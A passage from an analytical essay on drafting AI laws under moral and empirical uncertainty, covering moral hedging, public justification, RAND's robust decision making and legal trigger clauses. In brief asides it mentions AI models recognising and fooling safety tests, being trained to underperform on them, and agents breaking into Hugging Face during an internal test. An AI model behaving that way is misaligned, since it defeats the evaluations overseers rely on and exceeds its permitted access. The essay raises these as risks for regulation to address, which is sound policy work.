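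MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, since a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven would outweigh every earthly consideration. They admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. Their reply is a fair answer to someone who wants to hedge over facts but not over morals, though it doesn't help a legislator decide how to vote. They also suggest that an absolute prohibition may only rank acts, without implying that one is infinitely worse than another. Doug could then combine the views with a voting method that uses only rankings.

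Two simpler fixes also have problems. A legislature could ignore views below some level of confidence, but any cut-off would be arbitrary, and the small risks it repeatedly ignores can add up to a large one. It could instead cap the stakes, but then saving one more life would count for less merely because others had already been saved.

### Following one view, or letting views bargain

Some philosophers avoid comparisons by following the view they find most credible. A legislator would then vote for no rule whether their confidence in the wide view was 10 percent or 49 percent. This approach is easy to apply, but it ignores every other view, no matter how much is at stake.

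The result can also depend on whether people count versions of a theory as separate views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90 percent confidence in utilitarianism and 10 percent in egoism. If utilitarianism comes in ten equally credible versions, each gets 9 percent and egoism becomes the favourite. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended acting on the favourite view, gave up that approach in 2022. It can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation, according to every view the person takes seriously, than another available series.

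Bostrom (2009) sketched an alternative in which each moral view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the decision-maker's confidence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. He offered this as a metaphor that was not "literally and exactly correct". Newberry and Ord suggest giving each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so that a majority can't simply ignore a minority.

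In the invented example, the narrow view would have 90 delegates and the wide view 10. Without a deal, the outcome would be a lottery with a 90 percent chance of no rule and a 10 percent chance of licensing. On the narrow view, the lottery is worth −3.9 and disclosure −2.7. On the wide view, the lottery is worth −187.0 and disclosure −142.0. Both groups would therefore gain by agreeing on disclosure. The narrow view's delegates would turn down the trigger rule because it is worth −5.3 to them, which is worse than the lottery.

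Multiplying all the wide view's scores by a thousand would leave this bargain unchanged, because delegates compare options only by their own view's scores. The parliament therefore needs no common scale, and higher stakes don't give a view more influence. But the result depends on the voting procedure. Under ordinary majority voting, the 90 delegates could vote to have no rule, with no need to negotiate. For this reason, Newberry and Ord regard the parliament as a family of methods, and they choose their own procedure only tentatively.

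When the decision is about money, a person can also divide the budget. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a way to split donations among charities in proportion to the donor's confidence in the views that recommend them. A legislature could divide a research budget this way, but it can't divide a licensing requirement, because a licence is either required or not.

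### Whether moral doubt calls for hedging at all

The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that moral ignorance doesn't call for hedging as factual ignorance does. He thinks a good person cares about things such as other people's suffering. Someone who hedges between moral views instead wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, and Weatherson considers that motive a fetish. On his view, a legislator who doesn't know whether AI models are dangerous should hedge, but one who knows the facts and is unsure only whether future people count should do whatever the true moral view requires.

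Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering blame. If people's moral beliefs changed what they ought to do, a false moral view would excuse those who acted on it, but Harman thinks false moral views don't excuse people.

The obvious reply is that people have to act even though nobody can look up the true moral view. MacAskill and colleagues add the case of Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that eating a person would be wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If only factual doubt mattered, she might need to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which seems bizarre. The case is especially relevant to AI policy, where people may be unsure whether they disagree about what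 a system is like or about what would make it matter morally.

Weatherson also objects that someone who hedges between moral views should be just as unsure about how to hedge. In the invented example, following the favourite view leads to no rule, the parliament leads to disclosure, and expected choiceworthiness leads to the trigger rule. Averaging the three methods would require confidence in averaging, which is open to the same doubt, and so on without end. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* treats this as one of the three most serious worries about hedging. Sepielli answers that it may be better to account for more of one's doubts even if one can never account for them all. That seems right for practical purposes, but the legislature still has to choose among the three options.

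### From one person to a legislature

A person who hedges decides only their own actions, but a legislature that hedges imposes the result on citizens, many of whom have no doubts. It is also unclear whose confidence the formula should use. Ten percent confidence in the wide view could mean that every member is slightly sympathetic to it, or that a tenth of the members are certain of it and the rest reject it. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but in the second nobody is unsure, and most members would be making concessions to a view they think is false.

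Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, consider three ways to apply the theory to a government. An argument could address one uncertain person at a time, use only the levels of confidence a rational person might have, or treat society as having its own level of confidence. The last requires a way to combine people's beliefs and a decision about whose to include, and Barrett and Schmidt leave both open.

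The deeper problem is legitimacy. According to Peter (2012), in *Epistemic Foundations of Political Liberalism*, the core claim of political liberalism is that institutions are legitimate only if their justification can address everyone subject to them. Barrett and Schmidt examine a strict version, under which a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person, so it could never restrict people on grounds they could reasonably reject.

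Moral uncertainty gives this principle some support. If reasonable people object to a law, there is a real chance they are right. Many moral views also hold that coercion needs a special justification, while no plausible view holds that failing to coerce is wrong in itself. But the principle guards only against passing unjustified laws. It prevents many of these, but it also blocks justified laws, because a single reasonable objector is enough to rule a law out.

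Which laws can be justified to someone depends on what counts as justification. Barrett and Schmidt describe two people who both think that having no law would be disastrous. Each also thinks the other's favourite law would be disastrous, but both find a third law acceptable. If a law had to be everyone's first choice, the state could do nothing, whereas a lower standard permits the third law. In the invented example, a supporter of the narrow view could reject disclosure if the test were "better than nothing", since disclosure scores −2.7 on that view and having no rule scores −1.0. If the test were "something I can live with", disclosure would probably pass, and perhaps the trigger rule would too, but licensing would be much harder to defend.

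Even the lower standard fails when people disagree about who has moral status. Some reasonable people think that animals have none and would reject a severe restriction on meat. But farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, so someone only 5 percent confident that factory farming is wrong could still judge the expected moral harm disastrous without the restriction. Barrett and Schmidt refuse to call the objectors unreasonable, because academics take their position seriously. They conclude that public justification is a weighty principle, but that a government may override it when the moral stakes are high enough. The government needs a better reason when more people object or when they object more strongly.

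The exception would also cover laws for future generations and could cover protections for AI systems that might be sentient. Objectors most need the principle's protection in these disputes. The exception also depends on multiplying confidence by stakes, so it shares the formula's weakness, and a group that claims vast stakes can always ask for an override. A legislature that relies on the exception should at least say how confident it is and why, and choose the mildest rule that removes most of the moral risk.

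### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

Supporters of the narrow and wide views can both vote for disclosure without agreeing on who counts morally. One group may want it for the sake of today's consumers and the other for the sake of people not yet born. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties accept a rule or a result without resolving their deeper disagreement. Such agreements have a long history in constitutional law and helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

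Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed the approach for AI policy in 2021. They were concerned about a split between researchers working on existing harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about much more advanced systems. If the two groups fought in public, policymakers might treat both as interest groups. Stix and Maas thought the groups could agree on measures against AI-generated disinformation, limits on military uses, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. Rival AI forecasters have since taken a similar approach by drawing up a joint list of policies.

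Stix and Maas recommend such an agreement only when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. A dispute can be intractable because nobody expects an answer soon or the parties lack the time to work through it. Stix and Maas acknowledge that both conditions are matters of judgment. Someone who thinks AI policy can wait has less reason to accept the agreement.

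Their historical evidence is suggestive at best. They contrast nanotechnology researchers divided by a public quarrel in 2003 with the scientists who united against missile defences and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Governments had many other reasons to sign that treaty, and a few chosen cases can't show how often unity succeeds. The scientists who opposed missile defences also agreed more closely on concrete policy goals than many coalitions do.

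Stix and Maas worry most about agreements that are too shallow. A promise to "ensure responsible AI development" may only hide the dispute, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests gives developers something to do. The two call such a shallow agreement the worst of both worlds, because the parties stop arguing about principles and still get no policy. They therefore want every agreement to include specific, workable measures. Before the vote, drafters would then need to settle who must disclose what, to whom and by when.

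A specific agreement can still break down later, because parties who never discuss their reasons may not know which future questions will divide them. The trigger rule is especially vulnerable to this. Supporters of the narrow view lose little while it requires only disclosure, and they may vote for it expecting licensing never to start. Once a model passes the threshold, they face a loss of 30 if the model proves harmless, for the sake of people who they think don't count. They could then try to repeal the rule just when supporters of the wide view most want it. Requiring only disclosure is a weaker rule, but it has no threshold to set off this conflict.

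Stix and Maas also admit that two groups who settle on a policy early may stop talking before they discover that both would have preferred a different one. They regard these agreements as stopgaps and expect the deeper debate to continue. Courts may also need the results of that debate, because judges often look to a statute's purpose when its words are unclear, and legislators who voted for it for different reasons may have given it several purposes.

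## Robust decision making as a procedure, and how far it fits AI

People who support a rule for different reasons still need to know when it would fail to achieve what they want. In robust decision making (RDM), a RAND method, analysts start with a policy and run it through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures to find the conditions under which it fails.

RDM grew out of an argument about war games. In the early 1980s RAND, a US research organisation, invested heavily in computer simulations of combat. When Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The British task force needed two months to get there, and everyone knew which forces would fight. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations existed to provide "insight". The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions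 nobody could trust.

Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, later distinguished two uses of a model. In consolidative modelling, researchers combine established knowledge into a single stand-in for the real system. In exploratory modelling, they work out what would follow from many different assumptions, without treating any of them as correct. According to *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), a paper on using simulated AI agents in policymaking, exploratory modelling is useful because a set of runs can show when a strategy succeeds or fails, even if no single run is accurate.

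### From a proposed rule to the futures that break it

In an RDM study, the parties first list four things, which RAND abbreviates as XLRM. X stands for the uncertainties outside the policymakers' control, and L for the levers, or actions they can take. R stands for the relationships that connect uncertainties and levers to outcomes, and M for the measures the parties use to judge those outcomes. In the invented example of the four rules, X would include whether models are dangerous and how reliably a test detects the dangerous ones. The levers are disclosure and licensing. The payoffs stand in for R, and M is the total effect on society, although parties with different values could each add their own measure.

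Analysts then run each candidate policy through many futures, where a future is one combination of values for the uncertain inputs. The candidates often come from public debate.

Next, the analysts look for what the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. They often use an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). As *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) explains, PRIM starts with a box that contains every future and removes a small percentage of them at a time. Each cut is aimed at raising the share of failures in the box. The result is a short description such as "low rainfall and high demand".

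Analysts judge the box by its coverage, which is the share of all failures it contains, and its density, which is the share of its contents that are failures. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a box contains 150 of those failures and 50 successes. Its coverage and density are both 75 percent. A smaller box might have a higher density but miss more failures.

The invented trigger rule is worth −35 in the dangerous world only if the trigger always fires. If it never fires, the rule amounts to disclosure, which is worth −70. If it fires in a share r of dangerous cases, the rule's average value there is −70 + 35r, so r must be at least 6/7, or about 86 percent, to meet the floor of −40. A false alarm in the harmless world loses about 30, as licensing does, which is still within the floor. The rule therefore fails in futures where models are dangerous and the trigger misses more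 than one danger in seven.

The parties use probabilities again when they compare trade-offs. If the chance of danger is one in three and there are no false alarms, the trigger rule has a higher expected value than licensing, even if the trigger rarely fires. If the chance is one in two, the trigger has to catch more than five in seven dangers to do better than licensing. Each legislator can see what they would have to believe to prefer one rule to the other.

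The parties then revise the policy and test it again. They could add a second test to the trigger rule. Two tests that each catch 70 percent of dangers, and miss them independently, would together catch 91 percent, enough to meet the floor. But if a model could recognise and fool both tests in the same way, the second would add very little. Revised policies are usually adaptive, with immediate steps, facts to monitor and responses prepared in advance.

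Robust decision making has no fixed standard of robustness, so the parties often choose one when they frame the problem. RAND's usual standard, small regret over a wide range of futures, is less sensitive to extreme cases than minimax regret is.

### Assumption-based planning

RDM incorporated an older RAND technique, assumption-based planning, which doesn't need a computer. RAND developed it to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. Planners take a written plan and list its load-bearing assumptions, the ones whose failure would make the plan fail. Many of these are implicit. Planners then decide which could fail during the plan's lifetime. For example, a plan to defend a mountain pass depends on the pass staying where it is, but planners don't need to monitor that assumption because the pass won't move in that time.

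For each vulnerable assumption, planners look for a signpost, an observable fact that would show the assumption is failing. They also consider shaping actions, which make failure less likely, and hedging actions, which prepare for failure or respond to it. If an army's plan assumes that an ally will open its ports, an election in the ally's country could be a signpost, signing a treaty with the ally is a shaping action, and arranging a second port is a hedging action.

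### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

An early RDM study by Robert Lempert and David Robalino illustrates the whole procedure. Economists broadly agreed that climate policy should include a carbon price, but they disagreed about whether governments should also subsidise low-carbon technology, because such subsidies had a mixed record. Lempert and Robalino compared four policies: no action, a carbon tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together. They measured each policy by world economic output and greenhouse gas emissions in the mid-twenty-first century.

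They built an agent-based model, which simulates many individual decision-makers, and linked it to a simple model of economic growth. Each simulated producer chose between high-, medium- and low-emitting energy technologies. Producers had imperfect information about a new technology and learned from their own experience or from others who had tried it. The technology could also become cheaper as more producers adopted it. If too many waited for others to go first, a good technology could spread slowly.

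The model had thirty uncertain inputs. Lempert and Robalino took plausible ranges for them from economic research and required the model to reproduce data on growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000. They also assumed that no technology would spread faster than the fastest on record. This still left a vast number of possible futures, so they used a search algorithm to pick a set of 1,611 that was as varied as possible. All of these futures matched the historical data, but their emissions in the middle of the century differed by up to a factor of ten.

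The tax and the subsidy both changed in response to events. The tax rose each year, but no faster than the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon, and it returned to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended permanently once the technology gained a large enough market share, or if it failed to reach a minimum share within a set number of years.

The tax alone and the combined policy consistently did better than no action or the subsidy alone. Scenario discovery algorithms didn't exist yet, so Lempert and Robalino used a statistical method to find the five inputs most closely linked to emissions. Four of them affected how easily producers could get stuck waiting for each other, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone did best when both the risk of getting stuck and the climate damage were small, and the combined policy did best otherwise.

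Wrongly choosing the combined policy also led to a smaller loss than wrongly choosing the tax alone. The study therefore favoured the combination for anyone who thought there was even a modest chance that market failures would slow new technology or that climate damage would be serious.

The comparison had explored only a few of the thirty inputs, so the researchers ran a second search through the others for futures that would overturn the result. It ran for most of the time they spent writing up the study and found no plausible counterexample. But the study didn't examine how one legislature could ensure that later ones keep raising the tax or end a failed subsidy, and an adaptive AI law would have the same problem.

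### Proposals and simulations for AI

Several researchers want to use this kind of modelling for AI. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends using RDM's stress tests instead of relying on contested forecasts. Mengesha also proposes a registry in which companies and agencies would file their planned responses to a crisis. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) suggests simulating AI regulations before they come into force, to reveal side effects and how people might adapt.

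Supporters have also sketched what a full study might contain. An agent-based model could simulate developers, regulators and the public. The uncertain inputs could include the pace of progress and the number of secret projects, and the policy levers could include audits, licences and monitoring of the chip supply. These sketches list the components of a model but do not yet include equations for how they interact, such as how a given audit changes a developer's behaviour.

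The simulations researchers have run so far cover narrower questions. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a rule for how much authority an organisation should give an AI system. In simulations with degraded, noisy, improving and reliable systems, the rule reduced the AI's authority when the evidence got worse and could increase it again when the evidence improved. These simulations stress-test an adaptive rule, but the rule governs decisions within an organisation, and the designers specified how the AI would behave.

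*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to public policy. The study combined participants' ratings of policies with experts' cost estimates and a language model's assessment of how well each policy would reduce harm. A search algorithm then assembled packages of policies. When all the criteria had equal weight, it chose only a few low-cost, highly rated policies, but when reducing harm had priority, it chose a larger and more varied package. The results show how the choice depends on people's priorities, but not how a package would perform if AI developed in an unexpected way, which an RDM study would test.

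People have also tested AI policies by hand against a single detailed story. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog, does this for strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they weren't careless. In the story, a US company has an AI system that may be misaligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can keep using the system and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and lose its lead. Liability doesn't help much then, since a developer that expects to lose either the race or control of its AI has little reason to fear a lawsuit. The post concedes that someone mainly worried about malicious use could find the story implausible. A single story can expose a hidden assumption, but it gives little evidence of how often that assumption would fail.

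No published study seems to have put a proposed AI law through the full RDM procedure.

### RAND's advice on artificial general intelligence

RAND published a good deal in 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it mostly defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found forecasts of when AGI will arrive too uncertain to plan around a single date. The median answer in a large survey of experts was 2047, while some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

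Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives from strategies that depend on the timing. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The second includes aggressive near-term safety requirements, which assume that AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes that it is far off. Officials who choose a strategy from the second group should state its assumption and decide in advance what would make them reconsider it. For example, they could revisit plans based on long timelines if AI automated more than half of AI research.

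The advice also matches each policy to the evidence it needs. Security measures should be based on what models can do in pre-release tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Policies on jobs can wait until displacement is measurable, although governments have to set up retraining programmes and unemployment insurance well before they need them.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as automatic "trip wires". They note that AI systems had already passed professional examinations and topped benchmarks designed to last for years, without any single milestone changing policy dramatically. This mainly shows that governments don't react when nothing obliges them to, so it is weaker evidence against legal triggers than it may seem. Their other reasons are stronger. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute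 their significance when a model reaches them.

This advice uses many of RDM's ideas but not its computational method. Sarma and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis of existing literature, and language models wrote most of the draft under their direction. They mention exploratory scenario modelling and assumption-based planning as possible supplements to current models of AI's economic effects.

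*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes closer to a stress test. Jackson describes four futures, in which the costs of AI accidents and misuse range from small to far greater than AI's benefits. He argues that resilience to such incidents would be an advantage in all four, especially the worst. In an illustrative graph, a country that gets advanced AI later but has 5 percent lower costs eventually overtakes the country that got it first.

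The result depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the leader 90, for a net gain of 10. The follower starts five years later, but its costs are 5% lower, at 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year and catches up about 11 years after it starts. If the leader's costs are only 20, the same 5% saving gives the follower an advantage of just 1 a year, and catching up takes 400 years. Running many such cases would show where resilience changes the outcome of the race and where it hardly matters, which Jackson's four futures can only suggest.

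Other RAND work relies on history, exercises and game theory. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, whatever course AGI takes. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advise a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis that also serves as a signpost of where AI is heading. Based on a later exercise in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better monitoring of AI proliferation and biological threats. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root,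 2026) models the race towards AGI as a game between rivals and identifies conditions under which they might cooperate. It does not test a policy across a large set of futures.

### Modelling without an accepted theory

The main obstacle to using RDM for AI is the R (relationships) in XLRM. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have no models with validated parameters that connect technical capability to changes in society. To test an AI law, a modeller would also need to know how developers would respond to it and how many accidents their response would prevent.

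Supporters of exploratory modelling can reply that a model doesn't have to predict. Bankes proposed the approach for cases where nobody can validate a single model. Analysts can run a policy under each competing theory. In their study of 100 climate models, Rennels and colleagues averaged over uncertain numbers within each model but kept the models separate, because experts disagreed on how likely each was to be correct.

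That reply is right about what models are for, but climate researchers had more evidence and existing work to build on. Fifty years of data ruled out many combinations of inputs in the carbon study, and Rennels and colleagues could assemble their models from published components. Someone modelling AI would have to invent much of the link between licensing and catastrophe. They could easily produce futures in which a rule fails and futures in which it succeeds, so the share of successes would depend largely on which futures they chose to include. The earlier method of counting states of the world has a similar problem, because its result depends on how the analyst divides them.

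A loosely constrained model is therefore better at finding a rule's weaknesses than at showing that the rule is robust. A single believable future in which a rule backfires may justify changing it if the change has few drawbacks. People can call the rule robust only if they believe that the model includes the futures that matter.

Another obstacle is that building the model often makes RDM too expensive for the people who would use it. Researchers have suggested an "RDM-lite" that uses quick models built from experts' judgments. Evidence that RDM improves decisions is also limited. It helped rival users of the Colorado River agree on where their water supply was vulnerable, but researchers have done only a few laboratory and field evaluations.

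Legislators could use a simpler check. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), climate economists most often deal with deep uncertainty by changing the model, the scenario or an uncertain number and seeing whether the result still holds. The trigger-rule calculation did this by changing one number.

### A compute threshold, checked by hand

Assumption-based planning needs no model of the policy problem. A hypothetical rule based on compute (the number of calculations used to train an AI model) might read, "A developer that trains a model with more than N calculations must have an outside evaluator test it before release." This rule has at least four load-bearing assumptions.

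| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models below N are not dangerous | A smaller model scores highly on a hacking test | Stop outsiders from copying large models' abilities into small ones | Cover smaller models that score above a set level |
| The regulator can find out how much compute a developer used | Developers' reports conflict with data centres' records | Require data centres to keep records | Give inspectors access to data centres |
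| The danger starts at release | A model causes harm during internal use | Isolate models during internal tests | Require outside tests before internal use |
| Tests reveal dangerous abilities | A model behaves differently when it recognises a test | Fund tests that are harder to recognise | Monitor models in use and allow the regulator to suspend them |

The assumption that danger starts at release has already failed, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The assumption about smaller models is likely to weaken over time. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, after three years a model trained with one-eighth of N could match one that just crosses the threshold today. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking the cost of training runs and whether more compute still makes models more capable, which would help a regulator notice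 such changes.

A revised rule could require outside tests before internal use or release if a model's training exceeds N calculations or if the model scores above a set level on a hacking test. This covers the known failure and some of the dangerous smaller models. But it relies more on testing, and Kokotajlo expects tests to become much less informative as models learn to recognise them. The compute threshold is therefore still useful, because a developer can't avoid it by training a model to do badly on tests.

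Mengesha points out that live signposts also need continuous funding and skilled staff, without which they become occasional check-ins that give no early warning. False alarms lead people to take the signposts less seriously, and missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. A regulator with a small budget might do better to monitor two of the four assumptions well than all four badly.

A committee could draw up such a table in an afternoon, although it would probably miss any assumption that all its members share. The table also doesn't show where to set N. A fairly simple model could help with that, without a theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe. It would estimate how many developers would cross different thresholds, and what testing their AI systems would cost, under several rates of growth in computing power.

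## Clauses that leave a question open or wait for its answer

Lawyers have long drafted statutes while relevant questions were still unsettled. Some clauses let a statute work without an answer, while a trigger delays part of the statute until a stated event or measurement provides one.

### Regulating something people can observe

The simplest device attaches a duty to an observable fact instead of the property in dispute. Drivers can argue about whether alcohol impaired them, so every US state also makes it an offence to drive above a fixed blood alcohol level, 0.08 percent in most states. The prosecutor needs a valid test result but doesn't have to show that the person drove badly.

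California's Senate Bill 53 works in a similar way. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can't escape those duties by arguing that its model is harmless, and the state doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

The weakness is that the observable fact is only a proxy for the risk. Decades of crash data link blood alcohol to accidents, but no comparable evidence links 10^26 calculations to catastrophe. Developers can also stay below the threshold deliberately, for instance by training a smaller model on a larger one's output. Choosing the number can also reopen the dispute, because a threshold so high that no developer will reach it gives the sceptics what they want, however neutral the wording.

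### Reserving a question for the courts

A "without prejudice" clause in a new law leaves some existing right or dispute as it was. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricts breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but its clause, section 1201(c), provides that nothing in section 1201 affects defences to copyright infringement, "including fair use". Congress could therefore protect the locks without deciding how much copying fair use allows.

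In practice the clause preserved less than it seemed to. A film student may have a fair-use right to copy a short clip and still have no lawful way past the lock, unless a special exemption applies. A federal appeals court concluded in 2001 that the clause protects certain uses of a work but gives nobody a right to break the lock first. The clause also raised a new question, whether breaking a lock is illegal only when it is connected to copyright infringement. A second appeals court required some connection in 2004, and a third rejected that requirement in 2010.

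Clauses that leave a question to the courts work best when the rest of the statute operates the same way whichever side wins. A bill that requires developers to report accidents could add that nothing in it affects anyone's right to sue for negligence. Reports would still arrive on time whether or not courts later held developers liable. Drafters can check for this by listing the possible judgments and reading the whole bill against each. But the clause doesn't help people who must act before the courts rule, and a ruling can take years.

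### Presumptions and the burden of proof

Under a rebuttable presumption, a court or regulator accepts a stated conclusion until someone proves otherwise. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 uses one for goods from China's Xinjiang region, where American officials can't freely inspect factories. Customs officers presume that anything made there, even in part, involved forced labour, and keep it out of the United States. An importer can overcome the presumption with "clear and convincing evidence". This puts the burden of proof on the importer, who has the best chance of finding out what happened in its supply chain.

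The European Union's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer then takes on extra duties, but can try to persuade the European Commission that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. This is gentler than a plain compute threshold because the developer of a large but harmless model has a way to avoid those duties.

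Whether a presumption can be rebutted depends on the available evidence. A developer can try to rebut a presumption about what its model does by testing the model. But where no test exists, the party with the burden of proof always loses, so the presumption becomes a permanent rule. A presumption that AI systems are sentient, or that they aren't, would have this effect today. Legislators who chose either one as a modest compromise would be deciding the question.

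### Fallback clauses

A law can also include a fallback clause, which sets out what happens if a court strikes down part of it. Congress wrote one into the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, which set yearly limits on the federal deficit and required automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded them. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, was to determine the cuts. Some members of Congress doubted that the Constitution allowed this, so the Act included a substitute procedure under which cuts would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

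In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the Comptroller General's role in the Act's automatic budget cuts, so the Act's substitute procedure took effect. Congress promptly used it to confirm the cuts already made for that year. But the substitute required Congress to vote on the cuts, and the Act was meant to make them without another vote. In 1987 Congress restored the automatic procedure by giving the Comptroller General's job to the President's budget office.

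If the legislature in the invented example passes licensing and a court strikes it down, no rule remains unless the law names a fallback. A clause naming disclosure as the fallback is worth having if the chance of danger is above 6.25 percent, because disclosure is then better than no rule. The clause has no effect if licensing survives.

A fallback is useless if it fails for the same reason as the main provision. American companies have challenged many disclosure laws as compelled speech, so a disclosure duty is a poor fallback for a provision that courts might reject on free-speech grounds. Judges may also find it easier to strike down a provision when they know something will replace it.

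### Laws that wait for an event

A trigger differs from all of these because the law itself changes when something happens. It also differs from a sunset clause, which depends only on the date.

The leading American precedent is *Field v. Clark*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1892. The Tariff Act of 1890 let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides in duty-free. If the President found that a country exporting those goods charged "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country. Rates Congress had already fixed would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee. Importers sued, arguing that Congress had given the President its power to make law.

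The Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress itself had decided what would happen and on what condition, and that the President only had to establish that the condition was met, as a "mere agent of the law-making department". Lawyers call this kind of law contingent legislation. Two justices rejected that part of the reasoning, and they had a point, since deciding whether a foreign tariff is "unreasonable" takes more judgment than checking a simple fact.

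Since 1928 the Court has also let Congress leave much of the response to officials, provided that the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. It applied that test again in 2025, but three justices dissented, and some members have long wanted stricter limits. A federal AI trigger would be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress specified the licensing requirements in advance than if it told an agency to do whatever seemed necessary once a model became dangerous.

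When a clause depends on a future court ruling, small differences in wording can matter. A 2021 Texas statute set a ban on most abortions to begin 30 days after the Supreme Court issued a judgment overruling *Roe v. Wade*. The Court published its opinion on 24 June 2022 but issued the formal judgment on 26 July, so the ban began on 25 August. In North Dakota, a judge temporarily blocked a similar ban because the attorney general had certified the ruling before the Court issued its formal judgment. A clause that depends on a ruling on AI training would have to specify which document counts and what happens if the court decides only part of the question.

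### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has a signpost to watch, someone to measure it, a threshold, a response, and a way to reverse the response. The invented trigger rule is incomplete compared with the 1890 tariff.

| Part | Tariff Act of 1890 | Invented trigger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Foreign duties on American goods | Score on a test of hacking ability |
| Threshold | Duties are "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" | A set score |
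| Who measures | The President | Not specified |
| Response | Import duties at rates fixed in the Act | Licensing |
| Way back | The President decides how long the suspension lasts | Not specified |

It is hard to choose who should measure because the developer knows the most about its model but also has the most to lose from a high score. A regulator has less reason to ignore a high score but may lack the staff to test for one. An outside evaluator may have the skill and the independence, but it needs access. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a statute that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest, and it has been wary of private lawmaking ever since. So it is safer for an official to make the formal finding, based on an evaluator's evidence. The statute should also cover the case in which nobody measures, for example by treating a missing test result as a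 score above the threshold.

When a rule depends on a measurement, whoever makes the measurement may distort it. The 1985 deficit law relied on forecasts, and an administration could reduce the required cuts by forecasting strong growth. The revised deficit target for 1990 was $100 billion, but the actual deficit was about $221 billion. A recession and the rescue of failed savings banks account for part of the gap, but optimistic forecasts had also made earlier targets look easier to meet. Congress largely replaced the targets with spending limits in 1990. An AI developer could likewise use weak methods to test its model, or train it to do badly on the test named in the statute.

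If a rule has no process for removing a designation, a mistaken one is permanent. The EU's AI Act lets a developer ask the Commission to reconsider a model's designation as a systemic risk, but no sooner than six months after the decision. The delay is sensible because without it, a model that scores close to the threshold could go in and out of regulation every few weeks. Setting the threshold for leaving lower than the threshold for entering would also help prevent this. But the easier it is to leave, the more often the regulator will remove the designation from a dangerous model.

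### Missed dangers and false alarms

Suppose the trigger fails to fire with probability q in the dangerous world. The rule's average value there is −35 − 35q, compared with −20 for licensing, so its expected regret is 15 + 35q. In the harmless world, a false alarm raises the rule's regret from 5 to 30, so if false alarms occur with probability f, its expected regret is 5 + 25f.

Licensing's largest regret is 30. The trigger rule's largest regret is higher than that when q exceeds 3/7, or about 43 percent. False alarms alone can't make the trigger rule worse than licensing, because even a trigger that always fires in the harmless world has a regret of exactly 30.

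Drafters can usually move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but doing so increases the other kind. The error rates in this comparison are also invented.

| Threshold | Missed dangers (q) | False alarms (f) | Expected regret if dangerous | Expected regret if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
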